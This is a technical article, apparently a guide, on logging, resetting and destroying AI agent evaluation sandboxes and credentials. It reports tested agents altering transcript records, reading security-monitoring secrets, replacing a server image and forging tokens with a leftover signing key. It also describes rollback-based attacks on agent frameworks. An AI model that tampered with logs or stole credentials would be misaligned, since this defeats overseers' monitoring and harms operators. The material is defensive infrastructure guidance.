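Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered some of the recorded commands or outputs in at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%. These alterations were small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with this finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received. OpenAI may instead have meant that agents never edited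 the logs after they were stored, and Wijk and colleagues found no successful case of that. But even an unedited log will be wrong if the sandbox sends it false information.

Because there was so much material, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of computing credits and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. This reliance was a further weakness. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators caught mistakes in its analysis. They noticed no deliberate deception but could not rule it out.

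Events must be both observed and logged outside the agent's reach. The harness can keep the list of commands it sent, but a monitor on the host should independently record which programs ran, and a network gateway should record the connections. If the three records conflict, investigators have a reason to look closer. Each recorder should immediately send its entries to a separate server that accepts additions but not changes, so that a reset cannot erase them. NIST similarly recommends constantly transferring logs to a small number of log servers. The credentials for these systems also need protection. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included some belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

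## Resetting an environment to a known state

A freeze preserves what a run left behind, so evaluators have to reset the environment before another run. They can undo the first run's changes one by one, discard the storage layer that holds them, restore a snapshot, or build a new sandbox from the image.

Suppose an agent repairing a Python project edits `parser.py`, a file in the project's Git repository. It also installs a package in the system's Python folder, starts a small web server that keeps running in the background, and adds a row to a test database on another machine. None of these changes should remain when the next run starts.

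### Four ways to reset

Undoing changes often takes the least work, but it works only for changes that somebody knows about. Git can return `parser.py` to its last committed version because the repository tracks that file. It has no record of the package, the web server or the database row, and an ordinary restore leaves new, untracked files in place. Work that the agent committed or stashed can also stay in the repository's hidden folder after the visible files look clean. The git history that gave Claude an unfair advantage in Anthropic's tests was a leftover of this kind.

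Some agent programs keep a separate "shadow" repository just for rollback. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two such programs. Cline, a coding agent, saves all the files in its workspace, including those the user's own repository does not track. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, skips any file larger than 10 MB and by default keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project. Neither saves running processes.

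Unlike Git, a cleanup script can uninstall the package, end the server and, with the right credentials, delete the database row. But it removes only what its author listed. Installing one package may have upgraded several others, and uninstalling it does not restore their old versions. The script should end the server before restoring any files, since a running process could change them again. Like evidence collection, it should run from outside the sandbox, where the agent is less likely to have altered the tools the script uses.

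A copy-on-write layer, such as a Docker container's writable layer, holds the modified copies of files, so a harness can undo file changes by discarding the layer, without a list of what changed. If an agent has edited a file, installed a package and started a web server in a container, deleting the container removes the edited file and the package and stops the server. If the harness replaced only the storage layer, the server would keep running with whatever it had already loaded into memory.

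A disk snapshot returns a VM's files to an earlier moment. The operator shuts the VM down, reverts the disk and starts the VM again, which ends the agent's web server. A full-machine snapshot also includes memory, so restoring it resumes the programs that were running when the operator took it. The agent's web server disappears because it started after the snapshot. Connections to other machines may not survive, and Firecracker's documentation does not guarantee a VM's network connectivity after it resumes. A snapshot also restores anything unwanted that it already contained, so evaluators should take it before the first agent runs and store it where no agent can change it.

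Rebuilding from an image means deleting the old sandbox and creating another. This removes the file change, the package and the server, but programs have to start and load their data again. The new sandbox may also differ from the old one if its setup script downloads software that has since changed. An agent may have replaced the image, as happened in OpenAI's package server in July, so evaluators should check the image's digest against a trusted record before rebuilding.

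| Method | Edited file | Installed package | Background server | Row in external database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git restore | Removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Cleanup script | Removed if listed | Removed if listed | Ended if listed | Removed if listed and the script has access |
| Deleting a container and its writable layer | Removed | Removed | Ended | Remains |
| Reverting to a disk snapshot and restarting | Removed | Removed | Ended | Remains |
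| Reverting to a full-machine snapshot | Removed | Removed | Ended | Remains |
| Rebuilding from an image | Removed | Removed | Ended | Remains |

Evaluators can run the database inside the sandbox, so that one reset covers both, or restore it separately from a saved copy before each run. Wu and colleagues reset the sandbox and its associated test services before every task in their experiments. Evaluators cannot reset the public web, but they can replace it with a fixed copy. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates an isolated environment for each task from a stored original that does not change. For web search tasks, it offers an offline mode in which every run receives the same previously collected pages.

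Failed runs also need a reset, because a run can change the environment before it fails. AlphaDiana, the measurement system by Zhou and colleagues, resets its pooled sandboxes before reusing them. In strict mode, it stops the evaluation if it cannot prepare a sandbox. It does not automatically retry attempts that write to a shared memory, because the failed attempt may have altered what the retry would read.

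### DeltaBox: returning to an earlier point in milliseconds

Some agents need to return to an earlier state during a run as well as between runs. In tree search, an agent tries one repair, tests it, and goes back to a saved state, called a checkpoint, to try another. Dong, He and colleagues (2026) present a sandbox for this kind of work in *DeltaBox*. They released it in May and published revised measurements in November.

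A checkpoint has to cover files and process memory together. If a rollback restores only the files, the agent program's memory still refers to edits that are no longer on disk. If it restores only the memory, the agent continues with files from a different attempt.

DeltaBox saves only what has changed since the previous checkpoint:

1. It briefly stops the agent's process and uses CRIU to write the changed memory to a file.
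2. It makes the current writable file layer read-only and places an empty layer on top, without copying any files. Standard Linux layered storage would have to disconnect the file system to do this, which takes tens of milliseconds and requires every program to close its files there.
3. The agent's process copies itself with `fork`, a standard operating-system call. The original freezes and becomes a template, while the copy continues as the agent.
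4. DeltaBox records the file layers, the memory file and the template under one identifier.

To restore the checkpoint, DeltaBox kills the current agent process, switches back to the recorded file layers and forks the template. Forking is fast because the new process shares each page of the template's memory until that page changes. If DeltaBox has discarded the template to save space, it rebuilds the process from the CRIU file instead.

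Most of this work happens while the agent waits for the model to respond. A separate process holds the connection to the model, so a checkpoint does not interrupt the request. DeltaBox can also save a checkpoint before the project's tests run and restore it once the agent has the results, which removes the temporary files the tests created.

Dong and colleagues replayed tree searches on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. Each search had 30 iterations and involved about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores. These were the average times:

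| System | Checkpoint (ms) | Restore (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 | 1.86 |
| CRIU with copied files | 567.6 | 609.5 |
| E2B, a commercial microVM sandbox | 1,072 | 424.7 |
| CubeSandbox, another VM-based sandbox | 839.8 | 643.9 |
| Firecracker incremental snapshots with a copy-on-write disk | 647.9 | 2,568 |
| Copied files, with earlier commands executed again | 313.2 | 14,221 |

The earlier version of DeltaBox took 14.57 ms to save and 5.14 ms to restore. The revised version takes about 9 ms to restore when it has to use the CRIU file.

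File-system snapshots come closest in speed. Dong and colleagues report that Btrfs and LVM, two Linux storage systems with built-in snapshots, take 10–100 ms to save or restore a state. But these snapshots omit memory, so the agent must restart and repeat its earlier steps. A Firecracker snapshot with a copy of the disk includes both files and memory, but it is slower, partly because it covers the whole VM, including the kernel and background programs unrelated to the agent's work.

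DeltaBox is faster because it restores processes inside a VM that keeps running, but this also makes it a weaker reset between runs. The restore program runs inside the VM, and DeltaBox does not roll back the VM's kernel, so an agent that had taken control of the VM could have altered either. `fork` also copies only one process, so forking the template would not by itself recreate a separate server that the agent had started. DeltaBox does not undo network activity either, so the database row from the earlier example would remain. It suits backtracking within a run, but a new VM is safer for starting an unrelated run.

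### Why training needs fast resets

Reinforcement learning requires far more resets than ordinary testing. At each training step, the developer starts many runs from the same environment, scores them and adjusts the model's weights. Each run needs its own copy of the environment, which is usually "warm", meaning the project and tools are already loaded.

If training waits for all the sandboxes, the expensive processors that run the model are idle in the meantime. Dong and colleagues calculate the share of time those processors are busy as

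U = (T_gen + T_train) / (T_sandbox + T_gen + T_train),

where T_sandbox is the time to create the sandboxes, T_gen the time the model takes to generate its runs, and T_train the time to update it. Using measurements from a model with 7 billion parameters and batches of 16 and 64 runs, they estimated that the processors would be busy 95–97% of the time with DeltaBox, 66–67% with E2B and 47–57% with CubeSandbox.

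Many developers avoid the wait by generating runs and training the model at the same time. But if the sandboxes are slow, the model may have changed several times before a run's results are ready. Dong and colleagues measure this delay in model versions as S = (T_sandbox + T_gen) / T_train and aim to keep it below 1. With 64 runs, S was 0.81 for DeltaBox, 1.58 for E2B and 2.71 for CubeSandbox. A training update took 4.51 seconds, so these figures imply that, compared with DeltaBox, E2B needed about 3.5 seconds more per batch and CubeSandbox about 8.6 seconds more. With 16 runs, all three systems missed the target.

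The advantage depends on short runs. In this experiment the model generated its runs in a few seconds, so a few seconds of setup made a large difference. If the runs took ten minutes, a four-second setup would leave the processors idle for less than 1% of the time. Where resets take up much of the schedule, developers have an incentive to reuse sandboxes without resetting them. When every run starts from a copy of one warm environment, a file left over in the original will appear in all of them.

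### Five ways a correct restore can fail

Restoring a checkpoint exactly can still put the agent in a situation that could never have arisen without the rollback. Wu and colleagues say that such a restore breaks execution continuity, and they identify five ways this can happen without anyone tampering with the checkpoint.

*Incomplete internal state coverage* means that the checkpoint omits something the agent needs to continue safely. In an attack on Hermes, Wu and colleagues had the agent remove malware from a project and scan the clean version. The task then failed, and the user restored the files from before the cleanup. The checkpoint did not include the passing scan result, which stayed in the agent's state, so the agent released the infected version as verified.

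*Inconsistent checkpoint state* means that the system has restored components from different moments. For example, the conversation may record that the tests passed while the files date from before the repair. This can easily happen in Cline, because a user can restore the files and the task history separately or together.

An *external state mismatch* arises when the restored state depends on something outside it that has since changed. In an attack on Cline, the agent had permission to set up mail forwarding on a test mailbox. It did so, then switched to a real mailbox for a read-only check. After the user restored the task history, the agent repeated the forwarding request. The mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so it began forwarding real mail.

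*Unbound nondeterministic replay* means an agent repeats a step after a restore and gets a different result, and nothing ties earlier approvals or checks to the original result. Suppose a release process tests a random sample of features and finds a fault, but crashes before saving the result. After the restore, the next sample may miss the fault, and the release goes ahead. An attacker who can trigger repeated rollbacks gets repeated chances at a favourable result. Replay can also distort an evaluation if the harness restores a checkpoint after each crash and still counts the result as one attempt.

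An *unrecorded external effect* occurs when restoring an agent erases its record of an action but does not undo the action. In an attack on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, the agent paid an invoice and then failed to retrieve the receipt. The restore used the latest checkpoint, which was saved before the payment, so the agent paid again under the same approval.

Wu and colleagues measured how often each failure occurred in 347 tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and AgentBench. They ran every task with five systems, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each run and checked the result. The percentages below combine the counts from both benchmarks.

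| System | What it saves | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent state | External mismatch | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The framework's own records | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 5% |
| CrewAI | The framework's own records | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2% |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest conversation turn | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3% |
| Cline | Project files and task history | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1% |
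| E2B | The sandbox's disk and memory | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | under 1% |

E2B avoided the two internal failures because it pauses the sandbox and saves its disk and memory at the same moment. A test result in memory therefore matches the files that the agent tested. The snapshot can't include a remote mailbox or database, however, so 16% of E2B's runs still had an external mismatch. It also doesn't determine what the model will do next, and half of E2B's runs produced a different relevant result on replay. E2B prevents the internal failures only if the agent's records are inside the sandbox because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a VM snapshot misses any records that the agent framework keeps elsewhere.

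These percentages can't be used to rank the systems by safety, because the systems save checkpoints at different times, and the researchers themselves chose to save E2B's after every completed tool call. CrewAI had no external mismatches because its checkpoint came at the start of the task, before the agent had relied on anything outside. Unrecorded effects were rare mainly because few tasks involved lasting changes to outside services.

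The researchers also counted any failure that could change the task's outcome as security-relevant, so many of the cases may be ordinary reliability problems. But they built attacks from 30 of the confirmed failures, assuming the agent's workflow included a malicious set of instructions, and all 30 succeeded.

Changing when a checkpoint is saved does not solve the problem of outside effects. A crash between paying a bill and recording the payment can lead to a second payment if the agent pays first, or leave the bill unpaid if it records first. Wu and colleagues tested both orders in 96 workflows, causing a failure between the two steps. Acting first went wrong in 90 cases, and recording first went wrong in 93.

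A better remedy is for the outside service to recognise a repeated request. If the agent attaches the same unique identifier each time it retries a payment, the service can make the payment only once. The agent has to save the identifier before the first attempt, or the restore will erase it too. Wu and colleagues also recommend storing exact values in checkpoints. They found 222 uses of "now" in the agents' saved state, a word that refers to a different time after every restore.

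### Repeated random numbers

Unique identifiers depend on random numbers, which can repeat across VMs restored from the same full-machine snapshot. Computers usually generate random numbers from an internal state stored in memory. The snapshot copies that state, so both VMs can generate the same sequence.

Ristenpart and Yilek (2010), in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, showed that this was a practical security problem. They opened a web browser in a VM, saved a snapshot and restored it twice, visiting a different secure website each time. Firefox sent both sites the same secret value, from which the browser and the site derive their encryption keys, so the operator of one site could work out the keys protecting the user's connection to the other. Firefox repeated the value in all three trials on both Windows and Ubuntu, unless the user moved the mouse enough to add new randomness. Chrome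 did the same on Ubuntu if it had visited a secure site before the snapshot.

The consequences were worse for servers. Ristenpart and Yilek recovered the private key of an Apache web server that used the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA). To sign a message with hash h, the server chooses a secret random number k, derives a value r from it, and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + xr) mod q,

where x is the private key and q is a public number. If two restored copies use the same k for different messages, r is also the same. Anyone who sees both signatures can subtract one equation from the other and calculate

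k = (h₁ − h₂)(s₁ − s₂)⁻¹ mod q, and then x = (s₁k − h₁)r⁻¹ mod q.

Ristenpart and Yilek did not test disk-only snapshots, but they expected these particular attacks to fail against them because the system has to restart and its programs initialize their random number generators again. The problem affected Linux's own generator as well as browsers and web servers. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which that generator produced exactly the same bits each time a VM resumed from the same snapshot.

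Amazon Web Services wanted to start microVMs quickly by copying snapshots, which Firecracker could restore in as little as 4 ms. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) explains why giving each copy's kernel new randomness is not enough to ensure that the copies generate different random numbers. Many programs take a starting value from the kernel once and generate their own numbers from it, so a copied program continues its old sequence even after the kernel receives new randomness.

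Repeated numbers cause ordinary errors as well as security failures. Two copies may give different records the same database key or mix up their log entries. They may also send an outside service the same request identifier for two different actions, and the service may ignore the second as a retry. In an agent test, one run could then fail because of another, even if both started from a clean snapshot.

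Brooker and colleagues proposed ways to tell programs that they have been restored from a snapshot, and to erase selected memory before a snapshot is taken. One mechanism they described, the VM Generation ID, had been in Microsoft's virtualization software since 2012, and Linux adopted it in 2022. When a VM resumes from a snapshot, Firecracker writes a new random 16-byte identifier into the VM's memory and notifies the VM's Linux kernel. The kernel immediately adds the identifier to its random number generator, so VMs restored from the same snapshot then produce different random numbers. Under the UAPI Group's specification, *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, an ordinary pause or reboot does not change the identifier, because neither creates a second copy of the VM.

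The slides for *#SNAPSAFETY*, a 2024 FOSDEM talk by AWS engineers, describe the mechanism as "slightly racy" because a program can request a random number before the kernel has processed the notification. Programs with their own generators still need a separate fix, which newer versions of Linux provide only to programs that use a new interface. The kernel advances a counter when these programs should obtain new randomness, as NetBSD describes in a report about the same weakness in its own system.

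AWS currently advises developers to use cryptographic libraries that get their randomness from the kernel, and a patched version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Every copy will still contain any key or identifier that a program generated before the snapshot, so AWS also tells developers to reset such values with a script that runs when each copy starts. Network settings also need to be reset, since two VMs with the same address can disrupt each other's connections.

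Evaluators sometimes want random numbers to repeat, for example so that every agent gets the same shuffled test data. They should set and report a fixed seed (a starting value for the random number generator) for that part of the task. If they relied on a copied snapshot instead, keys and request identifiers would repeat too.

### Environments that cannot be fully reset

Robots and laboratory equipment cannot be restored from a snapshot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for physical tasks, describes resetting as part of the experiment. A person or machine has to put the objects back, and how well and how efficiently they do it affects the results. ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents improve the training of physical robots, uses dedicated routines to reset the equipment automatically and check outcomes.

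A physical reset is only approximate. A cup may end up a centimetre from its original position, and a gripper wears with use. Evaluators can measure the starting position before each run and decide in advance how much variation to accept. Li and colleagues warn against resetting only to convenient positions. A robot that never starts with a cup on its side may score well without showing that it can handle a cup in that position.

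Simulators avoid these problems, but saved states can make the task much easier. Li and colleagues report results from Embodied First Exam, a benchmark in which coding agents control simulated robots. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's Codex coding agent, succeeded on 28% of the default tests when it had only the robot's sensors and could not reset the simulation. With unlimited resets and saved states, it succeeded on 53%. In 66% of those successes, the episode started from a saved state, which let the agent retry a difficult step without repeating everything before it. Nobody can restore a real robot's surroundings this way after it drops a glass, so a score obtained with resets is weak evidence of performance without them.

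A perfect reset can also limit what evaluators learn from repeating a test. If a simulation always responds the same way and its seed and the agent's memory are unchanged, running the same program again gives the same result. This confirms that the result is reproducible but doesn't show how the program performs under other conditions. To find out how reliable a robot program is, evaluators have to vary the starting positions or the seed.

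Other experiments do not allow a reset. In SlowLab, an agent manages four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year and then recommends one climate policy, which the evaluators score in weather the agent has not seen. Three low-cost agents ended up close to a standard grower's setting and did worse than a conventional optimization method that started from that setting. They had planted in two synchronized batches, so nothing they measured during the season changed what they planted. An agent that could restart the year might have corrected this on the next attempt. Without a reset, every later measurement in a greenhouse depends on earlier decisions, so evaluators should count the whole year as one run. SlowLab tested its agents on 48 different sites, which provided repeated trials without resetting any of them.

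## Destroying environments, stored data and credentials

Deleting an environment usually leaves its data on the disk. The host's file system removes the files' names and marks their disk blocks as free, but the contents stay there until something overwrites them. A later run cannot read those blocks through ordinary file commands, so deletion is usually enough to protect test scores. Sanitization, which makes the data unrecoverable, matters when a sandbox held passwords, attack tools or private data and somebody may be able to read the disk directly, such as an administrator, an agent that has taken control of the host, or the buyer of a used drive.

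### Where deleted data remains

| Location | Who may still read the data | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Disk blocks of deleted files | Anyone with administrator access to the host, or with the drive itself | Sanitizing the drive or destroying its encryption key |
| Cloud volumes, snapshots and backups | Anyone with the right permissions in the cloud account | Deleting each copy separately and destroying its key |
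| Cached image layers | Anyone who can download the image or administer the host | Deleting every image that uses the layer, including copies on other servers |
| Logs | Staff and programs with access to the log server | Deleting the entries there and in backups, or letting them expire |
| Main memory | An administrator, or sometimes another program under the same user account | Ending the program, after which the operating system normally erases the memory before reusing it |
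| Graphics-processor memory | The next program to use the processor, if nothing clears it | Clearing the memory or resetting the processor between runs |

A cloud volume is a disk that exists separately from the VM using it, so deleting the VM can leave the volume in place. Snapshots and backups are separate copies of the volume, so if a nightly backup ran while an agent was working, the agent's files remain in the backup after the volume is deleted. Cloud providers normally prevent the next customer from reading a deleted volume's contents, but customers cannot inspect the physical drives to confirm this.

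Image layers can preserve deleted files. If a developer copies an access token into an image in one build step and deletes it in the next, the second layer only hides the file, and anyone who downloads the image can extract the token from the first layer. The developer has to revoke the token and rebuild the image without it.

If an agent prints a password, the harness records it in the transcript and may send it to a log server, a monitoring tool and their backups. Append-only log servers prevent agents from altering or deleting evidence, but they also make a password hard to remove. Harnesses can filter out known passwords before storing the logs, and operators can revoke any that get through.

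Operating systems normally erase a page of main memory before giving it to another process (*Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms*, 2024), but this does not help while one program keeps running and reuses its own memory. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested software for running language models on a personal computer. They put a unique random identifier in each user's prompt, ran twelve users' sessions one after another in the same server process, and searched a copy of its memory. They recovered prompts from 11 of the 12 users, in 110 copies totalling about 10.8 MB.

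The server made these copies while parsing requests, inserting prompts into templates and enlarging strings, then released the memory without clearing it. Ibrahim and colleagues then changed the server to clear some of the places where it stored prompts. This reduced the leftovers to 78 copies and about 3.35 MB, but prompts from 11 users were still recoverable.

Evaluators who destroy every sandbox but leave the model server running may keep the prompts from all of their runs. Restarting the server should be more reliable than trying to clear each copy of the prompts from memory, because the operating system normally erases released memory before another process can use it. But a restart doesn't remove data on disk, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that some desktop programs built around these servers save prompts there as plain text. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally,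 one authenticated client could restore another's saved conversation in all 200 trials.

### Graphics-processor memory

Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own memory. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) showed that NVIDIA GPUs did not clear this memory between processes. A second process could recover everything the first had stored there if it requested the same amount of memory, and part of it if it requested a different amount. According to *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018), resetting the GPU did not prevent such leaks, so the whole computer needed a hard reboot.

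The best-known demonstration with a language model is *LeftoverLocals* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits. Its researchers tested 11 devices from seven GPU makers and found a leak in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm. Google confirmed that some Imagination GPUs were also affected. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices were not, and the researchers did not see the leak on the Intel hardware they tested.

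The leak involved local memory, a small, fast area where a GPU keeps data during a calculation. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp while a second program on the same GPU read what was left in local memory. The second program recovered about 5.5 MB from each GPU operation, or about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answers with few errors. It could do this even from a separate container. The researchers had replaced one part of llama.cpp with a more typical implementation, so the result does not directly apply to unmodified llama.cpp.

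Apple confirmed that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes for the leak, but in January 2024 Trail of Bits still found it on a MacBook Air with an M2 chip. Qualcomm fixed some devices through a firmware update, and Imagination released a corrected driver in December 2023. AMD began releasing updates in May 2024. Its security bulletin, *GPU Memory Leaks*, describes a new mode that prevents programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears the GPU's registers between programs. An administrator has to turn this mode on, and it can reduce performance. The bulletin's July 2025 revision still listed October 2025 as the target for some Windows drivers.

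Evaluators can avoid this kind of eavesdropping by giving each run exclusive use of a GPU, but they still have to clear it before the next run. According to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), the scheduler at the MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre makes each GPU visible only to the user assigned to it, then runs the manufacturer's clearing procedure when the job ends. Newer hardware has made resets more useful. ACM Queue reports that the reset that applies a change to the NVIDIA H100's confidential-computing setting also scrubs the GPU's memory and resets its registers before the next customer receives it. Clearing also matters for measurement, because reused graphics memory has inflated at least one test score.

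### Clear, purge and destroy

The main US guidance on sanitization is NIST Special Publication 800-88. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, replaced the 2014 version with Revision 2 in September 2025. In the public draft from that July, Chandramouli and Hibbard define sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", and they distinguish three methods:

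| Method | Protection | Device afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Against simple recovery through the device's normal interface | Usable | Overwriting every location the user can address |
| Purge | Against state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Potentially reusable | A drive's dedicated sanitize command |
| Destroy | Against state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Unable to store data | Melting or incineration |

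Overwriting is unreliable on flash drives because they contain spare storage that users cannot address, and they move data around to spread wear. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical capacity but only 900 GB is available, so overwriting all the available space could leave up to 124 GB of old data in place. Repeating the overwrite adds little protection, and the draft advises against the old practice of overwriting a hard drive many times.

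The right method depends on how sensitive the data is and who will have the drive next. Clearing may be enough for a drive with moderately sensitive data that stays in the evaluators' own data centre. If the drive held stolen credentials and is going to another company, purging or destroying it is safer.

Sanitizing one run's data is harder when other runs are still using the drive. A drive's built-in sanitize commands usually apply to the whole device, and the drive may have moved some of the run's data when it replaced faulty blocks. Chandramouli and Hibbard therefore prefer sanitizing the whole device where possible. If the other data has to stay, encryption can be used to erase only the run's data.

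The draft also distinguishes verification (checking that the procedure finished correctly) from validation (deciding whether the procedure was good enough). For example, if someone runs a degausser, a machine that erases magnetic media, on a flash drive, the procedure can finish correctly and leave the data intact. According to NIST's announcement, the final revision refers readers to IEEE 2883 and other standards for most techniques but keeps detailed guidance on cryptographic erasure.

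### Erasing data by destroying its key

Cryptographic erasure leaves the encrypted data where it is and destroys the key needed to read it. For an agent run, it could work as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a key-management service creates a random data key for the run.
2. The host encrypts everything it writes to the run's volume with that key. The service keeps only an encrypted copy of the data key, locked with a second key called a wrapping key.
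3. At the end of the run, the host disconnects the volume and clears the data key from its memory.
4. The operator destroys every remaining copy of the data key. Destroying every copy of the wrapping key also works, provided that nobody has an unencrypted copy of the data key.

Recovering the data is then as hard as guessing the key or breaking the encryption method, whichever is easier. The final revision requires a security strength of at least 128 bits, according to *nist 800 88 r2 media sanitization guidelines*, a summary by BitRaser, which sells erasure software. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible values, so finding it at a trillion guesses per second would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average.

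This method usually takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the drive. It may also be the only practical way to purge cloud storage, because customers can destroy their own keys but have no access to the provider's drives. With a separate key for each run, operators can erase one run and keep the others. Slides from the storage industry association SNIA (2024) describe a similar technique for drives, Key Per I/O, which allows a different key for each write. A separate server stores the keys, and the drive loses its copies when the power goes off. SNIA gives the example of erasing one person's data from a device that holds many people's data, but the technique would also suit agent runs.

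Cryptographic erasure fails if sensitive data reached the drive before encryption began, because an unencrypted copy may remain in a block that the system no longer uses. It also fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup or in escrow (storage with another party for emergencies). Encryption software may keep its key on the same disk as the data. In an agent test, the data key may also be in a copy of the host's memory that investigators saved as evidence.

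Even destroying every copy of the key makes only the data encrypted with it unreadable. The agent could read the volume's files while the volume was in use, and may have printed them in a log or uploaded them elsewhere. Some cloud services wait several days before deleting a key, in case the customer made a mistake. The operator can disable the key immediately, but should not record the data as erased until the service has deleted the key.

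### Revoking credentials and replacing keys

Deleting the file that contains an access token leaves the token valid, so the operator has to revoke it at the service that accepts it. If the service looks up each token in a database, the operator can delete the token's entry. Other services accept any unexpired token with a valid signature, without looking it up. For those, the operator has to add a list of blocked tokens, wait for the token to expire or replace the signing key.

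To replace a signing key, an operator creates a new key on a trusted machine, configures the services to accept it, and makes them reject the old one. In routine rotation, services accept both keys for a while so that users do not lose access. After a theft, this overlap lets the thief keep making valid tokens, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 with a leftover signing key. Services should then reject the old key immediately, even if every user has to log in again.

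OpenAI faced this trade-off twice in spring 2026, in incidents unrelated to agent testing. In March, an automated process that signed its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios, a software library. OpenAI thought it unlikely that the attackers had obtained its signing certificate but replaced it anyway, according to Techzine's *OpenAI replaces certificates following Axios incident* (2026). Users had to update their applications because older versions might stop working.

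The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that in May, malware reached two employees' devices and stole some credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI ended user sessions, replaced all credentials in the affected repositories and checked how people had been using them. It also issued new signing certificates but scheduled the old ones to be revoked on 12 June, which gave users time to update. A delay like this is easier to justify for a public application than for a test server, where an interruption may mean losing only a few hours of work.

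Revoking an agent's original credential may not be enough. An agent with administrator access can create a second account or add its own login key, and both may keep working after the original credential is revoked. Operators should search the service's records for everything each credential created or changed. They should also look for credentials that nobody gave the agent. Researchers cited in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) accuse OpenAI's agents of trying to steal API keys, although OpenAI says the tasks were benign.

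Evaluators can reduce this work by issuing separate credentials for each run, limited to the permissions the task needs and set to expire soon after the time limit. Separate credentials also make the records easier to interpret, because every action taken with a given token belongs to one run.

### Resources that outlive their run

Some resources remain because the harness deletes the sandbox but not what the sandbox used. For example, a Kubernetes service can create a load balancer, a cloud system that distributes incoming traffic among machines. If an operator deletes the cluster before the service, the load balancer may stay online with a public address because the software that would have removed it is gone. Other common leftovers are volumes, user accounts, and domain names that point to machines the evaluators no longer control.

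These orphaned resources cost money and can do harm. A volume may hold private data, and an account may still have permissions. If a domain name still points to an address the evaluators have given up, another customer may receive that address and the traffic sent to it.

A harness can make resources easier to find by labelling everything it creates with the run's identifier, an owner and an expiry time. A scheduled program can then delete whatever has expired. This program should run outside the sandbox and check that the run has ended before deleting anything, because a run that takes longer than planned may still need its database. Agents should not have permission to change the labels, since an agent could otherwise extend the expiry time.

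Labels do not find resources that an agent created without them. For that, operators need an inventory from the cloud provider itself. If E is everything that exists in the account, R everything that belongs to active runs and P the permanent equipment, the possible orphans are

O = E − (R ∪ P).

If the provider lists 40 volumes, of which 25 belong to active runs and 10 are permanent, operators should find out why the other five still exist, regardless of their labels. They should repeat this comparison for each type of resource and in every region, since many cloud tools show only one region at a time.

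It's safer to give each evaluation its own cloud account with a spending limit and no permanent resources. Anything left in the account after the last run is then orphaned, and closing the account is a final safeguard. Resources in other accounts and at other companies still need separate checks.

### Rebuilding a compromised host

If an agent may have gained administrator control of a host, operators should rebuild the host from trusted media rather than clean it in place. Cleaning tools rely on the kernel for their lists of files and processes. An agent that controls the kernel can leave items off those lists, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the host is clean.

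How much operators have to rebuild depends on how far the agent got. If it stayed in its container, deleting the container may be enough. If it gained control of a VM's kernel, they have to discard the VM, and if it gained control of the host, they have to rebuild the host and every VM on it. They also have to replace any credentials that were on the compromised machine or in its memory.

Operators should check the new image's digest on another machine. Before reconnecting the host, they also have to fix the flaw the agent used, or another agent may use it. They should restore only the data they need from the old host and leave behind programs, scheduled jobs and startup scripts, because any of these could reintroduce the attacker's changes.

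Reinstalling the operating system does not replace firmware, the software stored in chips on the motherboard, drives, network cards and GPUs. The agent may have altered firmware if it had administrator control of a physical machine or direct access to a device that accepts firmware updates. Suspicious activity that returns after a clean installation is another warning sign. An agent confined to a VM with simulated devices normally cannot alter the host's firmware.

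Operators can reinstall firmware through a separate management connection and compare it with the manufacturer's published values. For an H100 in confidential-computing mode, ACM Queue advises checking that the GPU is authentic and that NVIDIA has not revoked it for that use. Operators should replace any component they cannot establish is trustworthy. Cloud customers usually cannot inspect firmware, so they should report the compromise to the provider and move to another machine.

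### The teardown sequence

Teardown begins after the run has stopped and investigators have saved any evidence they need. Each step should leave a record on a system that the agent could not access with its credentials.

| Step | Action | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List everything the run created or could access, using the provider's records as well as the harness's | A dated inventory with the run's identifier |
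| 2 | Revoke credentials, end sessions and replace exposed signing keys | Revocation records, and a refused login attempt with each old credential |
| 3 | Delete accounts, load balancers, domain names and other outside resources | The provider's deletion records and a new search that does not find them |
| 4 | Delete the container or VM | Its identifier and final status |
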